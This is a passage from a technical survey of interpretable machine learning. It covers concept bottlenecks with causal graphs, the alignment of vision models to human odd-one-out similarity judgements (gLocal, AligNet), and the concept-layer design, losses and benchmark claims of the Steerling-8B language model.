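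Accuracy does not reveal errors in the causal graph, so good predictions are not evidence that the graph is correct. De Felice and colleagues corrupted their graphs by reversing, adding or removing arrows. When they increased the share of corrupted arrows from 5% to 100%, accuracy fell only from 71.8% to 70.2% on lung disease data, from 65.1% to 65.0% on protein data, and from 74.0% to 72.4% on weather data. They present these small drops as robustness.

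The graph therefore has to be tested separately, which is possible only where the true graph is known. With 10,000 examples, De Felice and colleagues' procedure made 1 mistake on the lung disease graph (8 arrows), 7 on the protein graph (17 arrows) and 22 on the weather graph (66 arrows). The flat structure of an ordinary bottleneck has 11, 23 and 117 mistakes on the same graphs. With only 100 examples, the procedure made 6, 15 and 56 mistakes. These are well-known published graphs, so some of them may have been in the language model's training data, and results on a new problem could be worse.

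A wrong or incomplete graph can also make a biased model look fair. De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring rule in which attractive applicants count as "qualified", and qualified applicants with a pointy nose get the job. They fixed the value of "qualified" and measured how much the "attractive" concept still affected the hiring decision. The effect was 0.0% in their model and 11.8% to 21.9% in the ordinary and stochastic bottlenecks.

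That zero follows from the graph, where the only path from "attractive" to the decision goes through "qualified". But the weights in the final step come from the photograph, so the applicant's appearance could affect the decision without going through the "attractive" unit. Changing the photograph while holding the concepts fixed would test for this. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that someone could deliberately use a wrong graph to conceal a bias, and a graph that omits the path through the weights could conceal a bias by accident.

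## Fitting representations to human similarity judgements

Unlike concept labels and causal graphs, similarity judgements do not require anyone to name the concepts first. If a person looks at pictures of a dog, a cat and a truck and picks the truck as the odd one out, the choice shows something about how they group objects. Researchers can train a network so that the distances between its representations lead to the same choices.

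### The odd-one-out loss

Picking the odd one out of three images $i$, $j$ and $k$ amounts to picking the most similar pair. Let $S_{ab}$ be the similarity of the network's representations of images $a$ and $b$, such as their dot product. A softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities:

$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab})}{\exp(S_{ij}) + \exp(S_{ik}) + \exp(S_{jk})}$$

Suppose the similarity is 2 for dog and cat, 1 for dog and truck, and 0 for cat and truck. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the pairs have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network therefore picks the truck as the odd one out with probability 0.67. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice. It is 0.41 if the person picked the truck and 2.41 if they picked the dog.

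Most of this work uses THINGS, a dataset of 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. It covers 1,854 kinds of object, with one photograph of each. The choices cover about 0.4% of the over one billion possible triplets. Guessing would match people's choices 33.3% of the time, and even an ideal model could match only about 67% because people disagree with each other.

An early version of the idea, *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016), used ratings of how similar two images are. It gave each feature of a trained network one weight and modelled the similarity of two images as

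$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

where $f_{ik}$ is feature $k$ of image $i$. Ordinary linear regression finds the weights. Later methods also let features mix.

### Keeping the fine distinctions

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, froze the image networks and trained only a linear map that turns each representation $x$ into $Wx + b$. Their "naive" version minimises the odd-one-out loss on THINGS, with a penalty on large weights.

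The naive map damages the network's finer distinctions. Three random objects from THINGS rarely include two similar ones, so the loss falls when the map separates animals from vehicles but hardly changes if it merges all dog breeds. In a large CLIP network, only 12.2% of test images kept the same nearest neighbour after the naive map was applied.

The improved version, called gLocal, adds a term that protects these neighbourhoods:

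$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{odd-one-out}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\|W - wI\|_F^2$$

To compute $L_{\text{local}}$, the program converts each image's similarities to all other images into probabilities, once with the original representations and once with the transformed ones. The cross-entropy between the two is low when the image keeps its close neighbours. The last term pulls $W$ towards $wI$, a matrix that only rescales the representation ($w$ is the average of $W$'s diagonal entries). With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour. Without $L_{\text{local}}$ the figure was still 73.7%, so the last term accounts for most of this preservation.

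The results below are for the large CLIP network. Five-shot accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier trained on five labelled images per class. Anomaly detection means spotting images that don't belong to a given class, and guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with people on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Five-shot accuracy (average) | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
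| Anomaly detection (average) | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

The naive and gLocal versions match human choices almost equally well, yet their five-shot accuracy differs by 22 points. Agreement with human choices is therefore a poor guide to how useful a representation is. The harm from the naive map also depends on the task, since it lowered five-shot accuracy in all three CLIP networks tested but improved anomaly detection in two of them.

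gLocal helped most when the classifier had to recognise unfamiliar members of a broad category. On one such task, the large CLIP network improved from 65.3% to 71.9%. On photographs of textures, two other CLIP networks lost about one point. Networks trained only on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, gained on the broad-category tasks but hardly at all on other few-shot tasks. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the map on deliberately wrong choices. This either changed nothing or made accuracy much worse, so the gains do seem to depend on the content of the human judgements.

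### A teacher that imitates people

A linear map can only rearrange what a network already represents. Retraining all the weights could change more, but 1,854 photographs are too few for this. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, therefore use the human data to train a teacher, which then labels a much larger set of images. They call the method AligNet:

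1. They fit a linear map to THINGS on top of SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on images and text. This raises the teacher's match with people from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. They run the teacher on ImageNet and group its photographs into clusters of similar images.
3. They draw 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gives a probability for each of the three pairs.
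4. They retrain other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities.

The teacher also learns how divided people are likely to be. THINGS doesn't record this directly, so VICE, a statistical model of the choices, is used to estimate it. For an ambiguous triplet, the teacher can then give probabilities such as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

The students' loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} D_{KL}\big(p_s^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_s^{\text{student}}\big) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

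where $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $\theta$ the student's weights and $\theta_0$ their values before retraining. The second term has the same purpose as the penalty on $W$ in gLocal: it preserves what the student already knows. Before the softmax, the program divides the student's similarities by 100, so similarities of 200, 100 and 0 give the familiar 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### Agreement at coarse and fine levels

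To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show three different categories, fine triplets show three images of one category, and boundary triplets show two images of one category and one of another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model's score is how often it matches the majority. The longer preprint of the paper, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, gives these scores before and after retraining:

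| Model | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained to classify | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| ViT-L, trained to classify | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| DINOv1, trained without labels | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
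| One person, against the other four | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The two classifiers performed close to chance on coarse triplets, although they separated neighbouring categories about as well as people do. Classification training trains a network to tell a lizard from a fern, but not to place lizards nearer to dogs than to plants. In the original ViT-B, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures. After retraining, they were close to other animals.

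The retrained models exceed the human figure on coarse and boundary triplets because the majority's choice is more predictable than any one person's. They remain below it on fine triplets. The smaller gain there makes sense because THINGS contains almost no comparisons within a category.

Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to roughly 0.4–0.5.

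Part of the improvement can come from copying a strong teacher, even one that has not learned from human judgements. When ViT-B learned from the same teacher without the human data, its coarse score rose from 36.1% to 56.2%, nearly two-thirds of the full gain. DINOv2's score fell from 57.4% to 49.4% with that teacher, so its whole improvement depended on the human judgements.

### Effects on accuracy

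Muttenthaler and colleagues tested one-shot learning, in which a linear classifier learns from a single labelled image per class. Retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also helped every model on BREEDS, four tests of distribution shift in which the training and test images show different subtypes of the same category. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then be tested on poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

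Ordinary accuracy changed less. A linear classifier on the retrained ViT-B correctly classified 77.6% of ImageNet's standard test images, compared with 75.7% for a standard ViT-B in another group's survey. This comparison is rough because the two groups probably measured accuracy differently. In the same table, accuracy on corrupted images rises from 34.3% to 72.3%, but the preprint's own before-and-after tests found an average gain of only 1.8 points. On a version of the ImageNet test with corrected labels, the average gain was 1.5 points. Retraining slightly lowered SigLIP's accuracy on corrupted images and on drawings and sculptures. For the newer SigLIP2, it either made little difference on such tests or lowered accuracy. Retraining seems to help less when a model is already strong.

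The preprint also isolates the effect of the human data on few-shot learning. Students of the teacher without human data gained nearly as much in one-shot accuracy as students of the human-aligned teacher. The human-aligned teacher had a consistent but small advantage, doing better in 80 of 110 comparisons. Human judgements therefore don't account for most of the improvement in few-shot learning. They may matter more on BREEDS, where the original teacher improved after training on labels from its human-aligned copy. Retraining directly on THINGS, without a teacher, mostly reduced one-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

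### When agreement with people helps

The effect of alignment also depends on which kind of similarity people judge. The judgements in THINGS mostly reflect what the objects are. In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* (2024), Sundaram, Fu and colleagues trained models on judgements of how alike two pictures look, which also reflect layout, the subject's position and camera angle. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), the resulting models were better at counting objects, retrieving images of a particular object and dividing an image into regions. On other tasks, including medical imaging, Sundaram and colleagues report only that performance was "widely preserved".

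*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) tested a third kind of judgement by comparing models with people's ratings of distorted images. Using larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation usually improves classification accuracy, but in this study it made the models agree less with people about which distortions look worse.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied 491 image networks that nobody had trained to match people. They measured alignment by yes-or-no questions such as "Is the dog closer to the cat than to the truck?" and treated a person teaching a network as someone sending answers over a noisy line. If the two disagree on a share $\epsilon$ of questions, each answer carries

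$$C(\epsilon) = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of useful information. With 10% disagreement, this is 0.53 bits, so the network needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. With 30%, it needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers carry no information. Above that, they become informative again, because a network that disagrees 90% of the time can simply reverse every answer.

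The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, with few-shot learning worst at medium alignment. Networks with high or low alignment did learn better from few examples than those in between, even after allowing for their ImageNet accuracy. The most aligned networks were also more robust to misleading photographs and to sketches.

The theory explains the low end of the U less well. A network that organises images in a way unrelated to how people do it would agree with them on about half of the questions, which is the theory's worst case. The theory predicts an advantage at the low end only for networks that reverse most human answers, and it is hard to see why ordinary training would produce them. The finding is also only a correlation, so it cannot show that making a network more human-like would help it.

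### Results from 2026

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) independently tested nine AligNet models. They matched human judgements on 57.9% of triplets, up from 48.0% before retraining. They also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, somewhat better, with the correlation rising from 0.35 to 0.40. The retraining used no brain data, so this improvement suggests that the models learned more than how to perform one psychological task.

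*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) argues that training a model on very broad distinctions can also make its representations more human-like. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) takes models that predict brain activity and fits them to the similarity judgements of a group or one individual, while preserving the models' original predictions.

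Aligning a model with human similarity judgements may also make it easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that those that better matched people's coarse similarity judgements also had more interpretable features. Models that were better at visual tasks were not necessarily more interpretable. But six models is a very small sample, and nobody had changed a model's alignment to see whether its interpretability also changed.

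Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, measured interpretability by whether a person who has studied a feature can predict where it will activate in a new image. They found that self-supervised models (trained without labels) were consistently less interpretable than models trained on labelled images. This seems to conflict with the scores on coarse triplets, where DINOv2, a self-supervised model, started far ahead of the classifiers. Differences in the models and measures may explain this, but it is still unclear whether similarity training makes individual features easier to understand.

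### Matching where people look

People can also guide a network by marking the parts of an image that matter. In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed a loss that penalises a network for being sensitive to irrelevant parts of the input:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_d \left(A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log \hat y_k\right)^2$$

Here $x_d$ is one input value, such as a pixel, and $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. $A_d$ is 1 if a person has marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. If someone marks the background of a bird photograph, the penalty is high when small changes to the sky would change the predicted species. However, the derivative covers only small changes, so the prediction could stay the same under slight variations in the sky and still change when grass replaces the sky.

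In 2022, Fel and colleagues introduced the neural harmonizer, which uses people's judgements of which parts of ImageNet photographs are important. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, it trains networks to rely on the same features people do without losing accuracy.

A network can rely on the same part of an image as people do without using the same concept. For example, it can concentrate on a bird's wing but identify the species by the wing's texture. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* also measured how much the regions that drive each model overlap with those that people attend to. This overlap did not correlate significantly with how well people could locate a feature's activations (0.14, p = 0.80). With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.9 to be significant, so this result does not rule out a moderate relationship.

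### What distances leave open

Matching people's similarity judgements cannot determine which direction in a representation stands for which concept. The rotation problem applies here too, because rotating the representation doesn't change the similarities or the odd-one-out probabilities. Suppose one unit stands for "animal" and another for "large", with a mouse at (1, 0), an elephant at (1, 1) and a truck at (0, 1). Rotating the representation 45 degrees clockwise moves them to (0.71, −0.71), (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The similarities are still 1 for mouse and elephant, 1 for elephant and truck, and 0 for mouse and truck, but neither unit stands for "animal" or "large" any more.

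The penalties in gLocal and AligNet do favour some rotations over others, because they keep the new representation close to the old one. But that only preserves the original network's axes, and there was no particular reason for those to match concepts. VICE avoids the problem with the extra assumption that each object can be described by a few non-negative numbers, since most rotations would make some of them negative. People can often name the resulting dimensions. However, AligNet uses only the choice probabilities from VICE, so the student networks are never trained on its dimensions.

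The judgements are also ambiguous. Someone who picks a truck as the odd one out from a truck, a dog and a cat may have noticed that it isn't alive, is made of metal or has wheels. More triplets can separate these reasons if they include living things without fur, metal objects without wheels and so on, but the answers still don't include names for the reasons. Judgements about everyday objects also can't teach a network distinctions that they never involve. For example, two knee x-rays that differ only in a bone spur would probably both count as "x-ray" in any coarse comparison.

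Similarity training can still make broad concepts easier to find. After AligNet retraining, the directions in which the representations varied most separated animals and food from furniture, clothing and musical instruments. A probe could use such a direction to detect "animal". But researchers would need labelled examples to find that direction, and would then have to change the activations along it to test whether the model uses it.

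## Language models trained with a concept layer

Ten clinical concepts are nearly enough to grade a knee, but even a hundred concepts are not enough to predict the next word of an arbitrary text. That word may depend on the topic, the tone, the grammar, a name from the previous page, or a line of arithmetic. A concept layer for a general language model therefore needs a very large set of concepts, a side channel, or both.

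Text also makes labelling harder. A language model computes a separate hidden state for every token, but a concept such as "ranked-choice ballot counting" usually takes several tokens to express, and "formal tone" describes a whole passage. The activations for single tokens therefore have to be trained using labels for passages.

### From classifying text to writing it

In 2024, Aya Ismail and colleagues extended the concept bottleneck from classifiers to generative models, which produce new data instead of a label. Changing a concept's value in these models changes what they generate. Later versions generated protein sequences and predicted how single cells would look under different conditions.

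Chung-En Sun and colleagues applied concept bottlenecks to language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). According to Guide Labs, Sun's team used ChatGPT to define concepts for particular tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or sorting news by topic. Guide Labs considers such concept sets good for their tasks but far too narrow for a model that also has to handle code, mathematics and scientific writing. Backpack language models, from 2023, need no concept list because they learn several "sense" vectors for each word, which have no names.

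Ismail later co-founded Guide Labs. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a concept layer for a general language model. Guide Labs released the weights of the finished model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026), and a technical report followed in June. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

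### Labelling a trillion tokens

Nobody could label that much text by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic pipeline called Atlas. It split 6.6 million sampled documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, such as "streaks" and "random generation" for a passage about a video game.

This gave 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted them by meaning into 80,000 groups, and Mistral rated how well the tags in each group fitted together. About 17,000 groups failed. Mistral named the others, and merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts. Adding about 80 tones and a few dozen other categories brought the full list to 33,732 entries. A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled 11 billion chunks of training text.

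The labels are rough. Mistral rated the smaller model's labels on new chunks using a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 means that the concept is only tangentially related and 3 means that it is moderately present. The average rating was 2.94.

A fluent name can also hide a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs tested the names on people. For each concept $c$, it listed the words $w$ that are unusually common in chunks with that label, as measured by their lift:

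$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "dividend" is one word in 1,000 in chunks about investing but one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100. Nine annotators named 100 concepts from lists of high-lift words, without seeing the existing names. They rated the words as forming a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called the list incoherent or noisy in 17%.

Eight annotators then rated how well names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of similar concepts 2.72 or less. The study supports the naming method, but it covered only about one concept in a thousand. It did not test whether any unit in the language model represents the concept it is named for.

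### One hidden state in three parts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Most language models write one token at a time from left to right, while a diffusion model learns to fill in masked tokens, several at once and in any order. Steerling-8B does this in blocks of 64 tokens. Guide Labs chose this design partly because concepts span several tokens, but it also tested the concept layer on ordinary left-to-right models.

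The concept layer comes after the last transformer layer. At each token position, the transformer has computed a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer writes it as a sum:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of known concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the concept's embedding, a learned vector. The second sum does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any one position.

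The output head then gives every token $y$ in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, by multiplying $\bar h$ by that token's weights $W_y$. Because this step is linear, the logit is exactly the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, $h = (3, 2)$. The known concept "finance" has the embedding (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, and "risk" has (0, 1) and 0.5. One unknown concept has (1, 1) and 0.8. Together they add up to (2.6, 1.3), which leaves a residual of (0.4, 0.7). If the output weights are (1, 0.5) for "stock" and (0.5, 1) for "soup", the logits split as follows:

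| Part | "stock" | "soup" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.80 | 0.90 | +0.90 |
| Risk | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Unknown concept | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Residual | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Total | 4.00 | 3.50 | +0.50 |

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the unknown concept doesn't affect the choice between the two words, even though it supplies 30% of the logit for "stock". Setting "finance" to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the logits to 2.2 for "stock" and 2.6 for "soup", which makes "soup" the more likely word.

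The embedding of "finance" is the same in every context, so an active "finance" unit always favours "stock" over "soup". Each known concept in this layer is in effect a weighted list of words, and the transformer below sets how strongly to apply each list. This works well for topics but less well for sarcasm, because sarcastic remarks can use almost any words.

### Four losses

Pretraining minimises the sum of four losses, all with a weight of 1:

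$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{indep}}$$

The language-modelling loss $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the cross-entropy for the masked tokens. The concept loss has to use labels that apply to a whole chunk, so Guide Labs first combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the chunk's tokens $t$ into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t})$$

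With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. Cross-entropy then compares the result with the chunk's label. For a chunk labeled "finance", one token with a high activation is enough to produce a low loss, so the model can activate the concept only on the words about finance. But in a chunk of 150 tokens, an activation of just 0.02 on every token gives 0.95, so a faint signal spread over the whole passage can produce an equally low loss.

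Missing labels also cause a problem, because the concept loss penalises the model for activating a concept that a chunk isn't labelled with, even if the chunk contains it. The annotator learned only from lists of concepts present in each chunk, so a missing label may just mean that the labelling overlooked the concept.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent the part of $h$ that the known concepts don't. If $\hat k_{\text{GT}}$ is the known part computed from the true labels, the target for the unknown part $\hat u$ is $h - \hat k_{\text{GT}}$, and the loss is the squared distance between $\hat u$ and this target. If the unknown concepts match this target and the known concepts match their labels, the residual is zero.

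The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating what the known ones already carry. For a batch of $B$ tokens and hidden states of $d$ numbers, it is

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(B-1)}\big\|\Psi^{T}\Phi\big\|_F^2$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are the known and unknown parts for each token, minus their averages. The loss is zero when no number in one part is correlated with any number in the other. As with concept whitening, uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

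During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses update only the small network that computes the unknown concepts, so only the language-modelling and concept losses train the transformer. In this respect, pretraining resembles the multi-task training that Koh and colleagues compared with their bottlenecks.

### Teacher forcing against leakage

Because the known activations are graded, the language-modelling loss can cause leakage. Koh and colleagues' independent training avoids this, but it would train a language model only on true concept values, and the model has only its own predictions to use when it generates new text.

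Guide Labs therefore uses true values only some of the time, a method called teacher forcing. At the start of pretraining, the output head always receives $\hat k_{\text{GT}}$, and the share of true values then falls to a half. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, letting the share fall to zero did not affect accuracy, but the concept embeddings matched their names much less closely. On a scale from 1 to 5, the match levelled off near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the share stayed at a half.

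This is good evidence that the language-modelling loss makes concepts drift away from their names when nothing prevents it. Guide Labs still lowered the share of true values to zero in the final 150 billion tokens of training, which it calls mid-training, so that the model would learn to work with its own predictions. The embeddings still matched the concept names after this stage. However, this match measures only an embedding's direction, and an activation can leak information even if its embedding points in the right direction.

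### Exact attribution without a bottleneck

The residual is defined as $h$ minus the two concept parts, so adding all three gives back $h$ exactly, as Guide Labs notes. When Steerling-8B runs normally, deleting the whole concept layer and sending $h$ straight to the output head would produce the same text.

The attribution is exact for the same reason. It would also be exact for meaningless concepts, since any direction in any language model allows an exact split of this kind. Replacing the embedding of "finance" in the example above with an arbitrary vector, (0, 2), changes the contributions to "stock" to 0.90 from "finance", 0.25 from "risk", 1.20 from the unknown concept and 1.65 from the residual, which still add up to 4.00.

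Correcting a concept is also more complicated than in an ordinary bottleneck. If someone sets "finance" to zero and the program recomputes the residual, the residual makes up the difference and the logits don't change. The correction works only if the residual keeps its old value.

The concept layer is a bottleneck only when training removes the residual. Training did this at random, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, and the output head then had to predict the text from the concepts alone. Those concepts included the unknown ones, so the procedure did not require the named concepts to predict the text by themselves.

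Guide Labs has changed its design on this point. In the version that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025, the output head received only $\hat k + \hat u$, and models with and without the concept layer had almost the same benchmark accuracy throughout training. In the June report, however, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a residual had clearly worse loss from the start. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. Guessing scores 25%, so leaving out the residual removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

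One possible explanation is that the later design restricts the unknown concepts more. To save memory, it confines their 101,196 embeddings to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the residual has to carry more.

The announcement of Steerling-8B reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the known and unknown concepts together hold most of the information needed to answer those benchmarks. Two differences could explain why the result seems to contradict the June trial. The finished model had been trained to work without its residual, and a benchmark that compares a few possible answers is less sensitive than a loss measured on every token.

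### What the contribution score counts

To measure how much of a prediction goes through the concepts, Guide Labs averages this ratio over many predictions:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\hat k^{T}W_y| + |\hat u^{T}W_y|}{|\hat k^{T}W_y| + |\hat u^{T}W_y| + |\varepsilon^{T}W_y|}$$

Steerling-8B scores 0.876, but this score includes unknown concepts, which have no labels. The share of a prediction that a person can understand comes from the named concepts alone, so it is at most 0.876 and could be much smaller.

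The absolute values can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the known concepts contribute +10 to a logit, the unknown ones −9 and the residual +1, the logit is 2 and half of it comes from the residual, but the concept contribution is 19/20, or 0.95. As with "stock" and "soup", a large contribution may also make no difference to which token has the highest logit.

A better test of the named concepts would treat both the unknown concepts and the residual as a side channel. Debot and Marra's independence score would then measure how often the named concepts alone give the same token.

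### The cost in accuracy

Guide Labs says that the concept layer costs a small, fixed amount of accuracy that does not grow with scale. To test this, it trained four families of models: left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each of several computing budgets $C$, it trained models of different sizes and estimated the lowest loss $L^*$ that the budget allows. It then fitted the power law

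$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

A more negative $\alpha$ means loss falls faster as computing power grows. A second formula also estimated a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power and data. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Family | Exponent α | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
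| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

In both pairs, the fitted loss falls faster with the concept layer as computing power increases, so the gap narrows. The intervals for α don't overlap. For the left-to-right models, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the ratio of the loss with the concept layer to the loss without it by about 2%. If the trend continued, the models with the concept layer would eventually reach a lower loss than those without it.

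A more likely explanation, from Guide Labs, is that the concept list has the same length at every scale, so the concept layer takes up a larger share of smaller models. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. Small models with concepts therefore start at a disadvantage that shrinks with scale. The shrinking disadvantage could hide a penalty that increases with scale, so the study can't rule one out.

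The estimated floors are another reason not to extrapolate far. Both left-to-right families predict the same kind of text with the same loss function, so the loss due to the text's unpredictability must be the same for both. But the estimated floors differ by 0.66 nats, and their intervals don't overlap.

The range of the comparison is also narrower than Guide Labs' "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The models without concepts used budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and those with concepts used 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰. The two ranges overlap from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, roughly a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², 760 times the largest budget for a model without concepts.

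The small diffusion models with concepts predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. The forecast was 2.61 nats and the result was 2.72, so the typical probability the model gave the right token was about 10% lower than expected. A power law without a floor would have missed by 0.47 nats. This shows that developers can plan such models in advance. It doesn't show how much the concept layer affects the loss, because the forecast used only models that had one.

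### Benchmarks against other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and reports that it comes within about 10% of them on average. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Computing power | Average of 7 benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
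| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the six other models, which is 57.8, and 23% below the best one. Guide Labs says it beats the models with comparable budgets, but it beats only two of the three that used about twice its budget. The third, LLaDA, is also a diffusion model and scores ten points higher than Steerling-8B.

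Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scores 44.4%, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. It scored 14.0% before mid-training, which added a large amount of mathematics, so the lead probably reflects the training data. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the concept layer. Isolating it would require a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concepts.

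### Whether larger models are easier to understand

Guide Labs also makes the stronger claim that interpretability improves with scale. Across the small models with concepts, all four measures it tracked improved as computing power grew. Its fitted curves explain 50% to 73% of the variation between models, so much of the variation depends on other factors. For several measures, the data were too limited to show where the improvement would level off.

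To measure known concept alignment, a program finds the tokens whose logits a concept's embedding raises most, and Mistral rates how well those tokens match the concept's name. Steerling-8B scores 3.77 out of 5, below the forecast of 3.87. A score of 3 means a partial match, and 4 means a good match with some noise. Concept contribution was also below its forecast, at 0.876 compared with 0.919, while the known and unknown parts were less correlated than expected.

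Scale mattered less in these results than some design choices did. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the teacher-forcing trial reached an alignment of about 3.7 after about 30 billion tokens. Steerling-8B had over five times the parameters and 45 times the text, but its alignment was almost no higher. In another trial at the smaller size, concept contribution was about 0.80 with compressed unknown embeddings and 0.90 without compression. More training did not always improve alignment, which peaked near 4 in the first third of Steerling-8B's pretraining and then fell.

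The concept loss of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every concept is absent from nearly every chunk. The annotator assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each new chunk. If the 0.002 is an average over concepts, as its size suggests, a detector that gave every concept the same probability of 8/33,732, regardless of the text, would score about 0.0022.

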